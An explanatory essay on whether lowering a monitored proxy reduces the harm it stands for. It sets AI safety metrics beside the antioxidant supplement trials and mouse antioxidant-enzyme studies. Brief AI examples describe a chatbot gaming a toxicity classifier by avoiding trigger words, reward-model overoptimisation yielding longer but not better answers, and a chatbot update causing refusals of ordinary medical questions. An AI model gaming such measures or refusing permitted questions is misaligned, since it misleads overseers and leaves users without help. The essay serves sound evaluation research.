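# Does lowering a monitored safety measure reduce the harm it stands for? Antioxidant trials and AI systems

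## What it means to act on a measure that stands for a harm

Companies that run AI chatbots commonly pass the chatbot's replies through an automatic filter and count how many it marks as breaking the company's rules. Suppose a company updates its chatbot and the share of marked replies falls by half. The company still wouldn't know whether the chatbot hurts fewer people, because it counted marked replies rather than injured users. The number of injured users could have stayed the same or even risen.

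The strategy behind that count is much older than AI. People who want to prevent a harm often cannot observe it quickly or cheaply, so they record something that comes earlier or happens more often, and try to reduce that instead. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and they know a good deal about when it works because they have also run trials that recorded both the early measure and the later illness or death. It has worked with blood pressure, which *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) cites as a validated measure for trials of blood-pressure drugs. Antioxidant supplements are a well-known failure, and in some large trials the people who took them did worse than the people who did not. AI developers now use the same strategy, usually without recording the harm itself.

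### Terms

An outcome is the harm or benefit that people ultimately care about. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that describes how a person feels, functions or survives. For a chatbot, an outcome might be a user taking a dangerous dose of a medicine on its advice, or ending up believing something false.

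An intermediate is a state that people believe lies on the causal path between an intervention and the outcome. High pressure in the arteries is an intermediate for stroke, and a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice is an intermediate for injury to its users. A proxy measure is the recorded number, such as the reading from a blood-pressure cuff or the share of replies that a filter marks. It may track the intermediate, the outcome, both or neither. Medical writers often use "intermediate outcome" for both the bodily state and the test result, which is harmless unless an intervention changes the test result but not the state.

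A proxy measure becomes a surrogate endpoint when people use it in place of the outcome to judge whether an intervention works. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogate endpoints by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale in biology or epidemiology but too little clinical data to validate it. A "validated" one has strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit to patients. A chatbot company's count of flagged replies would be a candidate on this scale, unless someone had also collected data on outcomes.

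Many proxy measures in AI come from classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as toxic. The filter in the opening example is a classifier. The flagged-output rate is the share of a system's outputs that a classifier or a human reviewer marks as violating a rule. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer) instead of its text. Developers who train or tune a system against a classifier or a probe need to check the result with a held-out measure, which is a measure of the same thing that played no part in the training or tuning.

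It can be hard to say what a safety score measures. HELM Safety, a test suite for language models, averages the results of five benchmarks, and people commonly read that average as a measurement of how safe a model is. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit that uses methods from the study of psychological tests, treats the average as too mixed to check with those methods. It instead examines individual benchmarks that might each measure one property, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Only one of the five benchmarks had results that still varied enough among the audited models for a question-by-question analysis.

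### Four questions about a falling measure

Whether a fall in the measure means a fall in the harm depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did the intervention change the underlying state, or only the reading?
2. Does that state cause the harm?
3. Does the intervention affect the harm by other routes?
4. Does the effect depend on how far people push the measure?

A measure can change without any change in the harm it stands for. A developer who trains a chatbot against a toxicity classifier may produce one that avoids the words the classifier reacts to but is otherwise as hostile as before. Errors in the measuring tool can also make a measure misleading. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses tests in which a language model grades another system's outputs. If the grader is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only rescale the measured improvement.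 If its accuracy differs between them, the measured improvement can have the wrong sign, and running more test tasks makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A state can also accompany an outcome without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) may learn to score long answers higher. Developers who then train a chatbot to raise that score get longer answers that are no better.

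Cancer drugs are a familiar example of how a treatment can affect patients in ways a measure doesn't capture. A drug may help a patient by shrinking a tumour but also have effects elsewhere in the body that scans of the tumour don't show. DeMets and colleagues point out that these effects can differ between drug classes and even between drugs of the same class, so a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another. Similarly, an update to a chatbot could make dangerous advice rarer but also make the chatbot refuse ordinary medical questions, leaving some users without information they needed.

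A measure may track harm well over the range people have seen and badly beyond it, so it matters how far they push the measure. For example, lowering very high blood pressure prevents strokes, but if the pressure drops far enough, the patient will faint.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and a classifier flags 1% of them. The conversation ends in harm to the user in 20% of flagged cases and 0.1% of unflagged ones. That makes 2,000 harmful conversations among the 10,000 flagged and 990 among the 990,000 unflagged, or 2,990 in all.

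The company then changes the chatbot, and the number of flags falls to 5,000. This could happen in at least three ways. The change may turn half of the bad conversations into ordinary ones, with the ordinary risk of 0.1%. It may reword those conversations so that they escape the flag but remain just as harmful. Or it may fix them but also raise the risk in every unflagged conversation from 0.1% to 0.25%.

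| What happened | Flagged conversations | Harm among flagged | Harm among unflagged | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 2,000 | 990 | 2,990 |
| Bad conversations became ordinary | 5,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 1,995 |
| Bad conversations escaped the flag | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 2,990 |
| Bad conversations became ordinary, but all unflagged ones grew riskier | 5,000 | 1,000 | about 2,490 | about 3,490 |

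The company's dashboard shows the same fall each time, from 1% to 0.5%. Even where the change worked as intended, harm fell by a third rather than half, because a third of it had come from unflagged conversations. These conversations are so numerous that the side effect would have cancelled the whole benefit if it had raised their risk from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The company could tell these situations apart by checking what happened to users after conversations the classifier did not flag, but not by collecting more flag counts. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, it would find about 10 cases of harm if the bad conversations had become ordinary, about 20 if they had stayed bad but gone unflagged, and about 25 if the side effect had occurred.

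### Prentice's criterion

Statisticians have a formal way to describe what goes wrong in the bottom two rows. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, found existing definitions too loose because many of them required only that a surrogate correlate well with the true endpoint. He proposed that a measure counts as a surrogate only if a valid test for a treatment effect on the measure is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the outcome. This requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the patient's risk.

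Write $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. The criterion is then a conditional independence:

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp T \mid S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Prentice stated it for outcomes that unfold over time, using the death rate at each moment in place of $Y$ and the patient's whole history of readings in place of $S$. He added that the surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise we could infer nothing about the outcome from an effect on the surrogate.

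In the invented example, $T$ is the old or new chatbot and $S$ is whether the classifier flagged the conversation. When bad conversations became ordinary, the risk stayed at 20% for flagged conversations and 0.1% for unflagged ones, so the criterion holds. The risk in an unflagged conversation rose from 0.1% to 0.2% when bad conversations escaped the flag, and to 0.25% with the side effect. The criterion fails in both of those situations because the flag no longer indicates the same risk as before the change.

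The criterion is stricter than it looks because its requirements can conflict. Prentice considers a proposal to judge breast cancer screening by how many women are diagnosed with advanced cancer, which is quicker than waiting to count deaths. To meet the criterion, screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without such a diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are nearly harmless. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis, so the definition must be narrow enough that the cancers it includes are all about equally dangerous, whether or not the woman attended screening.

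Under the criterion, whether a measure counts as a surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to do so in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring any benefit and may never make up for the earlier damage.

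Later statisticians have kept the criterion mainly as a concept. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for reporting trials, rates it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), is estimating how much of a treatment's effect acts through the surrogate. The methods that can do this depend on untestable assumptions.

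### The surrogate paradox

The bottom row of the table is an instance of what Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in 2007, in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. An intervention improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the intervention makes the outcome worse. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, give a bare mathematical version:

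$$S = A + \alpha X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \text{noise}.$$

$A$ is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the rest, $X$ is 1 for half of the people (the young, say) and 0 for the others, and higher values of the surrogate $S$ and the outcome $Y$ are better. Treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1. But if $\alpha$ is large, $X$ affects both much more than the treatment does. With $\alpha = 10$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is about 0.94, and it approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

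Chen, Geng and Jia also showed that the paradox can occur with surrogates that satisfy the formal criteria of the time, including Prentice's. Prentice's criterion concerns whether a treatment has an effect and does not guarantee the direction of that effect. For example, suppose 100 replies all score 3 on a ten-point severity scale, where replies scoring above 5 hurt the user half of the time and the rest never do. An update moves 90 of the replies to a score of 1 and the other 10 to a score of 9. The average severity falls from 3 to 1.8, but the expected number of injured users rises from zero to five, even though the risk at any given score is the same as before.

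### Individual-level and trial-level association

In the invented example, a flagged conversation was at first 200 times as likely to end in harm as an unflagged one. This is an individual-level association, meaning that people or outputs with a worse reading on the measure have worse outcomes. A trial-level association means that, across many interventions, those that improve the measure more also improve the outcome more. Someone using the measure to decide whether to adopt a new drug or release a new chatbot needs a trial-level association, which a strong individual-level association does not establish.

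Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery. If tissue samples taken at surgery contain no remaining invasive cancer, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44, meaning that at any given time they suffered events such as a relapse or death at less than half the rate of the other patients. Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. That estimate comes from only 12 trials of quite different treatments, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 25%, but even 25% would be a weak association. In another group of breast cancer patients, who received drugs against the HER2 protein after surgery, time to recurrence or death was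 a much better stand-in for survival, with a corresponding figure of 85%.

A measure can predict patients' survival well but still be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on survival. The equations above partly explain this. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the measure and survival, whatever the drug does, and drugs can affect survival in ways that don't involve the tumour. Buyse and colleagues add what they consider arguably the most important explanation, that doctors react to the measure. A patient whose tumour has not disappeared may get more aggressive treatment after surgery, and this can close the survival gap between a drug with a high response rate and one with a low rate. Something similar could happen at an AI company that assigns extra human reviewers to whichever product has the worst flag rate.

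Schultzberg observes that developers of AI systems usually validate their tests by checking that an automatic grader agrees with human graders, or that a benchmark ranks models in the order people would. Neither check measures the effects of a change. In his running example, a customer-support agent is tested before release by grading whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's request correctly. The company wants to know whether the problem goes away, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level association are logically independent. The condition can hold exactly within every intervention while the test results carry no information about whether an intervention helps or hurts, and it can fail within every intervention while the test results predict the effect perfectly. Estimating the trial-level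 association requires a collection of past changes for which both the test results and the real outcomes were measured.

### Goodhart's law

People in AI more often discuss these problems as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

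*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four forms of Goodhart's law, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing by the measure alone gives disappointing results, as when a basketball team drafts players purely by height. In the causal form, the two are correlated but changing the measure does not affect the goal, as with the long answers. In the adversarial form, somebody manipulates the measure. In the extremal form, strong optimisation leads outside the range in which the correlation held, which is why it matters how far people push. This form is hard to anticipate because results within the ordinary range give little warning of it.

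*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the gap between measure and goal, particularly on how often that gap is very large. If huge gaps are rare but not rare enough (a "long tail" in statistics), hard optimisation tends to find the cases where the measure looks excellent and the goal has suffered. Two measures can therefore agree with the goal about equally well in everyday use but behave very differently once a developer trains a system against them.

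## Antioxidant supplements in human trials

Cells constantly make reactive oxygen species ("oxidants" for short), oxygen-containing molecules that react easily with whatever is near them. Many are free radicals, which have an unpaired electron and tend to damage DNA, proteins or fats by taking an electron from them. In 1956 Denham Harman, an American chemist and physician, proposed that this damage builds up over a lifetime and causes ageing. Researchers later extended this free radical theory of ageing to cancer, heart disease and other illnesses of old age.

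Antioxidants are substances that neutralise oxidants or limit the damage they do. Vitamins C and E and beta-carotene (an orange pigment in carrots, which the body turns into vitamin A) can do this in a test tube, and the body needs selenium to build some of its own antioxidant enzymes. If the theory was right, a cheap pill might prevent several diseases at once by lowering oxidants and so reducing the damage. Oxidative damage is the intermediate in this reasoning, and illness or death is the outcome.

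Observational studies seemed to support the idea. By the early 1990s epidemiologists had found less lung cancer among people who ate more fruit and vegetables rich in beta-carotene and related pigments, and among people with more beta-carotene or vitamin E in their blood. *The Vitamin E Saga*, a commentary for family doctors, describes studies in which people with coronary artery disease had lower vitamin E levels than people without it and were less likely to have taken supplements. *Selenium and Prostate Cancer Prevention* (Nicastro and Dunn, 2013) describes a study of toenail clippings, which reflect selenium intake over many months. The odds of advanced prostate cancer were about half as high in the fifth of men with the most selenium in their toenails as in the fifth with the least.

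These are all individual-level associations, and people who take in more antioxidants differ from others in many ways. US survey data cited by Nicastro and Dunn show that people who use dietary supplements have more education, smoke less, exercise more and eat more fruit and vegetables. Any of these differences could explain why they get less cancer. To find out whether the supplements themselves helped, researchers had to assign them at random.

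### The large trials

In the Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study (ATBC), researchers in Finland randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 to take vitamin E (as alpha-tocopherol), beta-carotene, both or a placebo every day, and followed them for five to eight years. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports 876 new lung cancers, with a rate 18% higher among the half of the men who took beta-carotene than among the half who did not. That is about 474 cases against 402, or five extra cases per 1,000 men. Deaths from all causes were 8% higher with beta-carotene (95% confidence interval 1% to 16%), mainly because more men died of lung cancer and heart disease. Vitamin E made no clear difference to lung cancer or total deaths.

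The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), in the United States, tested a larger dose of beta-carotene together with retinol, a form of vitamin A. Its 18,314 participants were smokers, former smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. The organisers stopped the supplements 21 months early because people taking them had 28% more lung cancers and a 17% higher death rate. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* calls the results "highly consistent" with those from Finland. The excess of lung cancer seemed larger among the heaviest drinkers but did not depend on people's blood levels of beta-carotene at the start.

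Beta-carotene had no such effect in the Physicians' Health Study. *Lack of effect of long-term supplementation with beta carotene* (1996) covers 22,071 American male doctors who took beta-carotene or a placebo every other day for about 12 years. In the beta-carotene group, 1,273 men developed cancer and 979 men died, compared with 1,293 and 968 in the placebo group. Only 11% of the doctors smoked when they joined, so the harm may be limited to people whose lungs are already damaged. But only 170 of the doctors developed lung cancer, too few to rule out an increase of the size seen in Finland.

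The Selenium and Vitamin E Cancer Prevention Trial (SELECT) grew out of two encouraging incidental findings from earlier trials. In ATBC, men on vitamin E developed less prostate cancer than men on placebo (11.7 against 17.8 cases per 10,000 men a year). In a trial of people with a history of skin cancer, selenium did not reduce skin cancer, but men taking it had 49% less prostate cancer after ten years. The SELECT researchers assigned 35,533 healthy men in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico to selenium, vitamin E, both or placebo. They stopped the supplements in 2008, after a median of about five and a half years, because neither was helping. By 2011, men who had taken only vitamin E had 17% more prostate cancer than men on placebo (620 cases against 529), or about one extra case for every 100 men. Total deaths did not differ between the groups. Nobody has convincingly explained why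 men who took both supplements had no significant increase in prostate cancer.

The table gives rates per 1,000 people per year.

| Trial | Supplement | Cancer | With supplement | Without | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC | Beta-carotene, 20 mg a day | Lung | 5.6 | 4.8 | +18% |
| CARET | Beta-carotene, 30 mg, and vitamin A, 25,000 IU a day | Lung | 5.9 | 4.6 | +28% |
| Physicians' Health Study | Beta-carotene, 50 mg every other day | Lung | 0.6 | 0.7 | No clear difference |
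| SELECT | Vitamin E, 400 IU a day | Prostate | 10.9 | 9.3 | +17% |
| SELECT | Selenium, 200 micrograms a day | Prostate | 10.1 | 9.3 | No clear difference |

(IU stands for international units, a measure of a vitamin's biological activity. For the synthetic vitamin E in SELECT, 1 IU is about 1 mg.)

Nicastro and Dunn think the selenium result may reflect who took part. In the earlier skin cancer trial, selenium protected only the men who began with low or moderate levels, and 78% of the men in SELECT started above that range. Selenium may help people who lack it but have no effect, or even cause some harm, in people who already have enough.

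### The pooled evidence on deaths

Most of these trials were too small or too short to detect a modest effect on deaths, so reviewers have combined their results. *Antioxidant supplements for prevention of mortality in healthy participants and patients* (Bjelakovic, Nikolova and colleagues, 2014) summarises a 2012 review from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review covers 78 randomised trials of beta-carotene, selenium and vitamins A, C and E, with 296,707 participants whose average age was 63. Among people assigned to supplements, 11.7% died, compared with 10.2% of the rest.

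The supplements raised the risk of death by 2% or 3%, according to pooled estimates that compare people only with others in their own trial. Dividing the overall death rate in the supplement groups by the rate in the placebo groups gives an increase of 15%, which is far too high because some trials had several supplement groups for each placebo group. If such a trial recruited people at high risk, it added many more deaths to the supplement total than to the placebo total.

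Even this small increase is distinguishable from chance under one statistical method but not under another. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that supplements have the same effect in every trial, gives an increase of 3% (95% confidence interval 1% to 5%). A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives an increase of 2%, with an interval from a 2% decrease to a 5% increase.

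The evidence of harm is stronger in the better trials. Bjelakovic and colleagues judged 56 of the 78 to have a low risk of bias, and in those the risk of death was 4% higher with supplements (1% to 7%). About 106 of every 1,000 people in the comparison groups died, so a 4% increase means roughly four extra deaths per 1,000 people during the trials. When the reviewers also left out trials that tested several treatments at once, 38 trials remained and the increase was 10% (5% to 15%). If weak methods explained the apparent harm, the increase should have been smaller in the better trials.

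The supplements also differed from one another. These are the results from the trials at low risk of bias:

| Supplement | Trials | Change in risk of death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-carotene | 26 | +5% | +1% to +9% |
| Vitamin E | 46 | +3% | 0% to +5% |
| Vitamin A | 12 | +7% | −3% to +18% |
| Vitamin C | 29 | +2% | −2% to +7% |
| Selenium | 17 | −3% | −9% to +3% |

Bjelakovic and colleagues concluded that beta-carotene and vitamin E seem to increase mortality, and that higher doses of vitamin A may too. They also concluded that regulators should treat antioxidant supplements as medicines.

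### Objections to the pooled analysis

Nutrition researchers had attacked earlier versions of this analysis. Balz Frei, who directed a research institute on vitamins, called it "a flawed analysis of flawed data" in a statement from Oregon State University, and complained that it disregarded more positive trials. Biesalski, Grune and colleagues (2010), in *Reexamination of a Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Antioxidant Supplementation on Mortality*, made the fullest case. They objected that the reviewers had:

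- combined different nutrients, in different forms and a wide range of doses, among people who ranged from healthy to seriously ill
- included small trials with few deaths, and counted deaths that came after only a few months of treatment
- counted deaths from every cause, including accidents and homicides that no vitamin could plausibly have affected

Some of these objections matter less than they seem. A trial in which nobody died provides almost no information on whether supplements raise or lower the death rate in relative terms, so adding 405 such trials would barely move the estimate. The absence of deaths in those trials is, however, a reason not to apply the figure of four extra deaths per 1,000 to healthy 30-year-olds. Accidents and homicides should be about equally common in randomly assigned groups, so counting them tends to hide an effect rather than create one. Small trials with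 few deaths get little weight in the pooled result.

Mixing doses and populations is a more serious problem. Bjelakovic and colleagues found that results varied between trials only slightly more than chance would produce, which suggests that pooling them didn't distort the results much. But most of the trials were too small to reveal any such variation. The estimates have also changed over time. Walker (2008), in *Antioxidant Supplements Do Not Improve Mortality and May Cause Harm*, summarised the previous version of the review, in which vitamin A raised the risk of death by a clearly significant 16%. That calculation left out trials involving selenium, an exclusion the critics also objected to. By 2012 the estimate had dropped to 7% and was compatible with no effect. The vitamin E result is fragile too, since its interval begins at zero. Biesalski and colleagues cite a reanalysis by other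 statisticians which found that vitamin E probably doesn't affect mortality at any dose.

Biesalski and colleagues re-examined 66 of the trials to see whether each had achieved its own main goal, which was never to reduce total deaths. By their count, 24 succeeded, 39 found no effect and 3 found harm. The successes are limited evidence of benefit because some were improvements in laboratory measurements, such as tests of immune function in elderly people, which may not have made anyone healthier. The count also gives a trial of a few dozen people the same weight as one with tens of thousands.

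Their better point is that seven of the eight successful trials in generally healthy people took place in groups that often lack vitamins or minerals. One was in Linxian, a region of China with widespread malnutrition, where people who took selenium, vitamin E and beta-carotene together had 13% fewer cancer deaths over five years.

Bjelakovic and colleagues partly answered the objection about doses in *Meta-Regression Analyses, Meta-Analyses, and Trial Sequential Analyses of the Effects of Supplementation* (2013), which separates low doses from high ones. Mortality was about 6% higher with beta-carotene above 9.6 mg a day and about 3% higher with vitamin E above the recommended daily allowance. Lower doses had no detectable effect, although there were few data on them. The same group repeated in *Antioxidant supplements and mortality* (2014) that supplements do not prevent disease and may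 cause harm, "especially in well-nourished populations". The two sides are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, because both think supplements are most likely to help people who are short of the nutrients. Such people make up a small part of the market in rich countries.

Newer work still does not support general use of the supplements. *The Triad of Risk*, a 2025 review, concludes that vitamin E at 300 to 400 IU a day does not significantly prevent or cause cardiovascular events. It does describe improvements in one illness, an inflammatory form of fatty liver disease, for which guidelines recommend vitamin E to some patients without diabetes.

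### Whether the supplements lowered oxidative damage

The researchers counted cancers and deaths among people who took the supplements, but in most of the trials they did not check whether the supplements lowered oxidants. Most summaries of the trials still conclude that lowering oxidants does not prevent disease, which follows only if the supplements did lower them. The chatbot company in the invented example had the opposite problem, because it counted flags but not injuries.

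Oxidants are difficult to measure directly because most react and disappear almost as soon as they form, so researchers usually measure the damage they leave behind. The best-regarded proxy is a group of molecules called F2-isoprostanes, which form when free radicals attack certain fatty acids in cell membranes and then appear in blood and urine. *High 15-F2t-Isoprostane Levels in Patients* describes isoprostanes as the most specific markers of this kind of damage, but also the most difficult to measure. Other tests look for damaged DNA or proteins. A fall in F2-isoprostanes shows less damage to fats, but it doesn't show that the body contains fewer oxidants or that DNA is less damaged.

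Roberts, Oates and colleagues (2007), in *The relationship between dose of vitamin E and suppression of oxidative stress*, used F2-isoprostanes to find out how much vitamin E it takes to reduce oxidative damage. They chose people with high cholesterol and unusually high levels of this damage, who should have had the most room to improve. They first gave participants 3,200 IU a day for 20 weeks and found that the full effect took 16 weeks to appear. Then they gave other participants 0, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 or 3,200 IU a day for 16 weeks. F2-isoprostanes fell more at higher doses, but the reduction was statistically significant only at 1,600 IU (35%) and 3,200 IU (49%). Roberts called vitamin E "a pretty poor antioxidant" in *Vitamin E's lack of heart benefit linked to dosage* (2007), an account from Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

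The men in SELECT took 400 IU a day, a quarter of the lowest dose with a significant effect. Those in ATBC took 50 mg, less than the smallest dose Roberts and colleagues tried. The smaller doses may still have had some effect. The Roberts study had 35 participants, according to a table in *The Effect of β-Carotene, Tocopherols and Ascorbic Acid as Anti-Oxidant Molecules*, so each dose group can have had only a handful of people, and a modest fall would have been easy to miss. If the reduction is roughly proportional to the dose, 400 IU would lower F2-isoprostanes by 6% to 9%. A reduction that small would make SELECT a weak test of whether lowering F2-isoprostanes prevents disease, just as a trial of a drug that lowered blood pressure by so little would be a weak test of whether high blood pressure causes strokes.

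Other small studies have had mixed results. *Oxidative Stress and Longevity in Okinawa* cites a trial in which up to 2,000 IU of vitamin E a day changed none of three markers, but the trial lasted only eight weeks, half the time that Roberts and colleagues found necessary. Other researchers have reported reductions at lower doses or over shorter periods, often using malondialdehyde, a less specific product of damaged fats. The choice of sample also matters. *Antioxidant properties of drugs used in Type 2 diabetes management* describes a trial in which vitamin E lowered F2-isoprostanes in the blood but not in the urine, possibly because the kidneys make some of their own. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The effect of co-administration of vitamin E and C supplements*, includes a trial in which men with high blood pressure took both vitamins for eight weeks. The isoprostane level in their blood fell,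 while it rose slightly in men on placebo. Supplements can therefore lower these markers in some people at some doses, so it is hard to guess how the markers changed in a large trial that never measured them.

Very few of the trials checked whether the supplements reduced oxidative damage. Halliwell, a biochemist, complained in *The antioxidant paradox* (2000) that none of the major trials of vitamin E for heart disease had shown that it reduced damage to fats in the patients. He argued that antioxidant trials should check oxidative damage, just as trials of blood-pressure drugs check blood pressure. Ten years later, Biesalski and colleagues reviewed a longer list of trials, including ATBC, SELECT and the Physicians' Health Study. None had selected people for high levels of oxidative damage or low levels of antioxidants, or determined whether the supplements reduced the damage. The SELECT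 researchers did test the blood of about 1,100 participants for selenium and vitamin E, and both had risen in the men assigned to take them. This confirms that the men took and absorbed the supplements, but not that the supplements reduced any damage.

The large trials therefore tested supplements. They did not test a verified fall in reactive oxygen species.

### No fall in damage, or a fall that made no difference

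An antioxidant may fail because it does not reduce oxidative damage, or because reducing the damage does not help. In the first case, the trial does not test whether reducing the damage would help. Halliwell made this argument about GISSI-Prevenzione, an Italian trial in people who had survived a heart attack. If vitamin E did not reduce damage to fats in these patients, no benefit would be expected even if such damage causes heart disease, and the researchers found none. He also wondered whether vitamin E might help only people with unusually high rates of damage.

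Alternatively, the damage may fall without making the patient any better off. This would be stronger evidence against the theory, and some trials have found it. In the Vitamin E Atherosclerosis Study, 332 healthy adults took 400 IU of vitamin E or a placebo every day for three years. According to Biesalski and colleagues, vitamin E reduced the amount of oxidised LDL ("bad" cholesterol particles damaged by oxidants) in the blood and made the remaining LDL harder to oxidise. Oxidised LDL was supposed to clog arteries, yet vitamin E did not significantly slow the thickening of the artery wall in the neck. *Oxidative Stress*, a 2022 review, describes a similar result in patients who already had coronary artery disease. High doses of vitamin E lowered markers of oxidative damage in their blood, but after two years their arteries were no different.

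Neither study settles the matter, because artery thickness is only a proxy for heart attacks and strokes, and two or three years may be too short to undo decades of damage. The healthy adults were also taking a dose at which Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in F2-isoprostanes. Vitamin E travels through the blood inside LDL particles, so it may protect them at doses that do little for the rest of the body. Researchers would therefore conclude that the supplement had worked as intended if they measured only oxidised LDL, but could conclude that it had barely worked if they measured only F2-isoprostanes.

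An ineffective dose is a reasonable explanation for many of the null results on vitamin E and heart disease, though probably not all of them. It cannot explain the extra lung cancers in ATBC and CARET, because a pill that doesn't affect oxidants should be harmless unless it does something else. Biesalski and colleagues list other effects of antioxidants, including changes to inflammation, to enzymes that clear toxins and to which genes are active. Beta-carotene may also promote oxidation in lungs exposed to cigarette smoke. Alternatively, the supplements may have lowered oxidants and caused harm by doing so, since cells use some oxidants as signals. We can't tell from the trials which explanation is right, because nobody measured oxidative damage in the lungs of the people who developed cancer.

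## Animal experiments that changed oxidant levels directly

Geneticists can give an animal extra antioxidant enzymes, or remove some, and record how long it lives. These experiments test the link between oxidants and ageing more directly than the supplement trials did, because biochemists know what each enzyme does to oxidants and can look for damage in the animal's tissues.

The enzymes work one after another. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with most of its energy, leak some electrons onto oxygen and so produce an oxidant called superoxide. Superoxide dismutase (SOD) converts superoxide into hydrogen peroxide, and catalase converts hydrogen peroxide into water and oxygen:

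$$2\,O_2^{\bullet-} + 2\,H^+ \xrightarrow{\text{SOD}} H_2O_2 + O_2, \qquad 2\,H_2O_2 \xrightarrow{\text{catalase}} 2\,H_2O + O_2.$$

Mammals have SOD1 in the cytoplasm (the main compartment of the cell), SOD2 inside the mitochondria and SOD3 outside the cell. Most of their catalase is in peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats. Superoxide does not readily cross membranes, so extra SOD in one compartment may not reduce superoxide in another. SOD also converts superoxide into hydrogen peroxide, another oxidant, which does readily cross membranes. "Lowering oxidants" can therefore refer to quite different changes.

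### Mice with more or less protection

Pérez, Van Remmen and colleagues (2008), in *The overexpression of major antioxidant enzymes does not extend the lifespan*, followed male mice of a standard laboratory strain called C57BL/6J. The mice made two to four times the usual amount of SOD1, of catalase or of a pair of enzymes. Earlier work had shown that cells grown from these mice withstood oxidants better than normal cells, and fruit flies with extra SOD had lived longer, so the researchers expected at least one group to outlive ordinary mice. None did. Lifespans are in days:

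| Extra enzymes | Mice | Mean lifespan | Median lifespan | 90% dead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 922 | 941 | 1,090 |
| SOD1 | 44 | 915 | 944 | 1,131 |
| Catalase | 44 | 916 | 949 | 1,099 |
| SOD1 and catalase | 47 | 922 | 945 | 1,098 |
| SOD1 and SOD2 | 54 | 899 | 914 | 1,075 |

With groups of this size, researchers can detect a change of about 10% in mean lifespan, or roughly three months. They could have missed a smaller benefit, but no group's mean lifespan was even one day longer than that of the ordinary mice.

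Van Remmen and colleagues had earlier tried the reverse, in *Life-long reduction in MnSOD activity results in increased DNA damage* (2003). Their mice had one working copy of the *Sod2* gene instead of two, and so had half the normal SOD2 activity in every tissue throughout life. At 26 months, which is old for a mouse, the DNA in their cell nuclei contained between 15% (heart) and over 60% (liver) more of a particular oxidised building block than that of ordinary mice, and twice as many of them had tumours. Yet they had the same mean and maximum lifespans as ordinary mice, and developed cataracts and changes in immune response to the same extent.

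Using oxidative DNA damage as a surrogate for cancer would have given the right answer in these mice, but using it as a surrogate for lifespan would have wrongly predicted early deaths. Presumably many of the extra tumours did not kill the mice.

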